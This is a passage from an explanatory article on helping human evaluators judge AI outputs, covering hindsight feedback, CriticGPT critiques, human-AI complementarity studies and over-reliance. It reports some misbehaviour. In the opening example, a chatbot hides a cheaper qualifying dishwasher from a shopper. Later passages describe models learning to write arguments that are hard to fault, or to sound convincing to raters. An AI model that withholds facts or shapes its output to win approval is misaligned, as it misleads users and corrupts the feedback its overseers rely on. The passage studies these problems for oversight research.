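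The chatbot can also exploit facts that the outcome doesn't reveal. In one example, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only a $950 machine, although a $770 one also had adjustable racks. The shopper would learn that the $950 machine met the requirement, but not that the cheaper one did too. A version of the method that reveals the features of all three products should remove this incentive, but real customers rarely learn so much about what they didn't buy.

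### Critiques written by a model

The hard part of evaluating a computer program or a long answer is often spotting its faults. A second model can write a critique that points out possible faults before the evaluator decides. In an early study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found the model's critiques substantially less helpful than those written by humans.

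Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) reported the reverse for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered program, and a model called CriticGPT learned from these ratings. Knowing the bug's location made the critiques easier to rate. Contractors who had a description of the bug also agreed more often when they compared critiques, though agreement doesn't prove they were right.

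CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time. CriticGPT also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that evaluators had rated "flawless".

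CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques included more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. However, they kept or deleted the model's comments more often than they added their own, so they may well have missed many of the bugs it missed.

McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of critiques. They didn't test whether reading a critique helped people choose the better of two programs, or whether it improved a reward learned from those choices.

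### Evidence or verdicts?

Later studies measured evaluators' own accuracy, though in judging facts or answering questions rather than comparing trajectories. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average person. But on 280 sentences where its confidence was low, its accuracy was only 60.5%, and people working alone did better.

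The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with these difficult sentences, with about 72 people in each group. Only search results shown with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. This help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant judged correctly, and did not lower it on those the assistant misjudged (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it). When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% where the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments made no significant difference in either case.

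*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign of over-reliance, but the effect is milder than the harm Jain and colleagues found, because people did no worse than without help even where the model was wrong. Having people answer smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answer, avoided the asymmetry but doesn't seem to have helped much. The reported differences imply that these people did about 8 points worse than unaided people where the model was right.

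Over-reliance on an assistant can damage a learned reward even when evaluators' average accuracy rises. Suppose unaided evaluators pick the true one of two claims 62% of the time, in both history and medicine. An assistant that knows history but repeats a medical myth raises their accuracy to 85% in history and lowers it to 45% in medicine. Average accuracy rises to 65%, but the reward gap that the learner fits between true and false medical claims falls from 0.49 to −0.20, so the learned reward now favors the myth. The assistant has replaced frequent random errors, under which the true claim still earned the higher reward, with a systematic error.

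The benefit may not last, either. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people after more practice, average unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full output with verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate. Neither this study nor the 2026 one trained a reward on the assisted judgements.

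### When more information doesn't help

Information helps evaluators only if they can apply it. People trained to judge by regret agreed with the rule but didn't apply it to the spaceship. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from search results alone, perhaps because people still had to find the relevant passage. A quotation that settles the matter takes evaluators much less work to use, but someone has to select it.

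Information from the system under evaluation can also mislead evaluators, because training can shape it to win approval. The question-answering model studied by Wen and colleagues learned to write arguments that were harder to fault, so showing evaluators more of them would probably have made their judgements worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. A separate critic is safer if its errors differ from those of the system it criticises, but they may not. McAleese and colleagues started CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same trained model, so the two may share blind spots. CriticGPT also learned from people's ratings and could therefore learn to sound convincing, although the inserted bugs gave the raters something definite to check. The hindsight experiments suggest that where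 the information comes from matters more than which model provides it. The chatbot's own underlying model could simulate useful outcomes because it didn't rely on what the chatbot had told the shopper.

Critiques are more promising for errors caused by lapses of attention. McAleese and colleagues thought contractors had missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they lacked specialised knowledge or the bugs were hard. A critique can direct an evaluator's attention to a fault they would recognise once they looked at it. It can also draw attention away from faults it doesn't mention.

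Giving evaluators more facts won't correct an error that comes from their taste. Suppose again that trajectory A is better than B by 2 and evaluators add 3 to B because it looks finished, which puts B ahead by 1. If they add all 3 because they believe B is finished, showing them that it isn't restores A's lead of 2. If 2 of the 3 points come from that belief and 1 from liking the look, showing them puts A ahead by 1. If all 3 come from liking the look, B stays ahead by 1 however much they learn about what happened.
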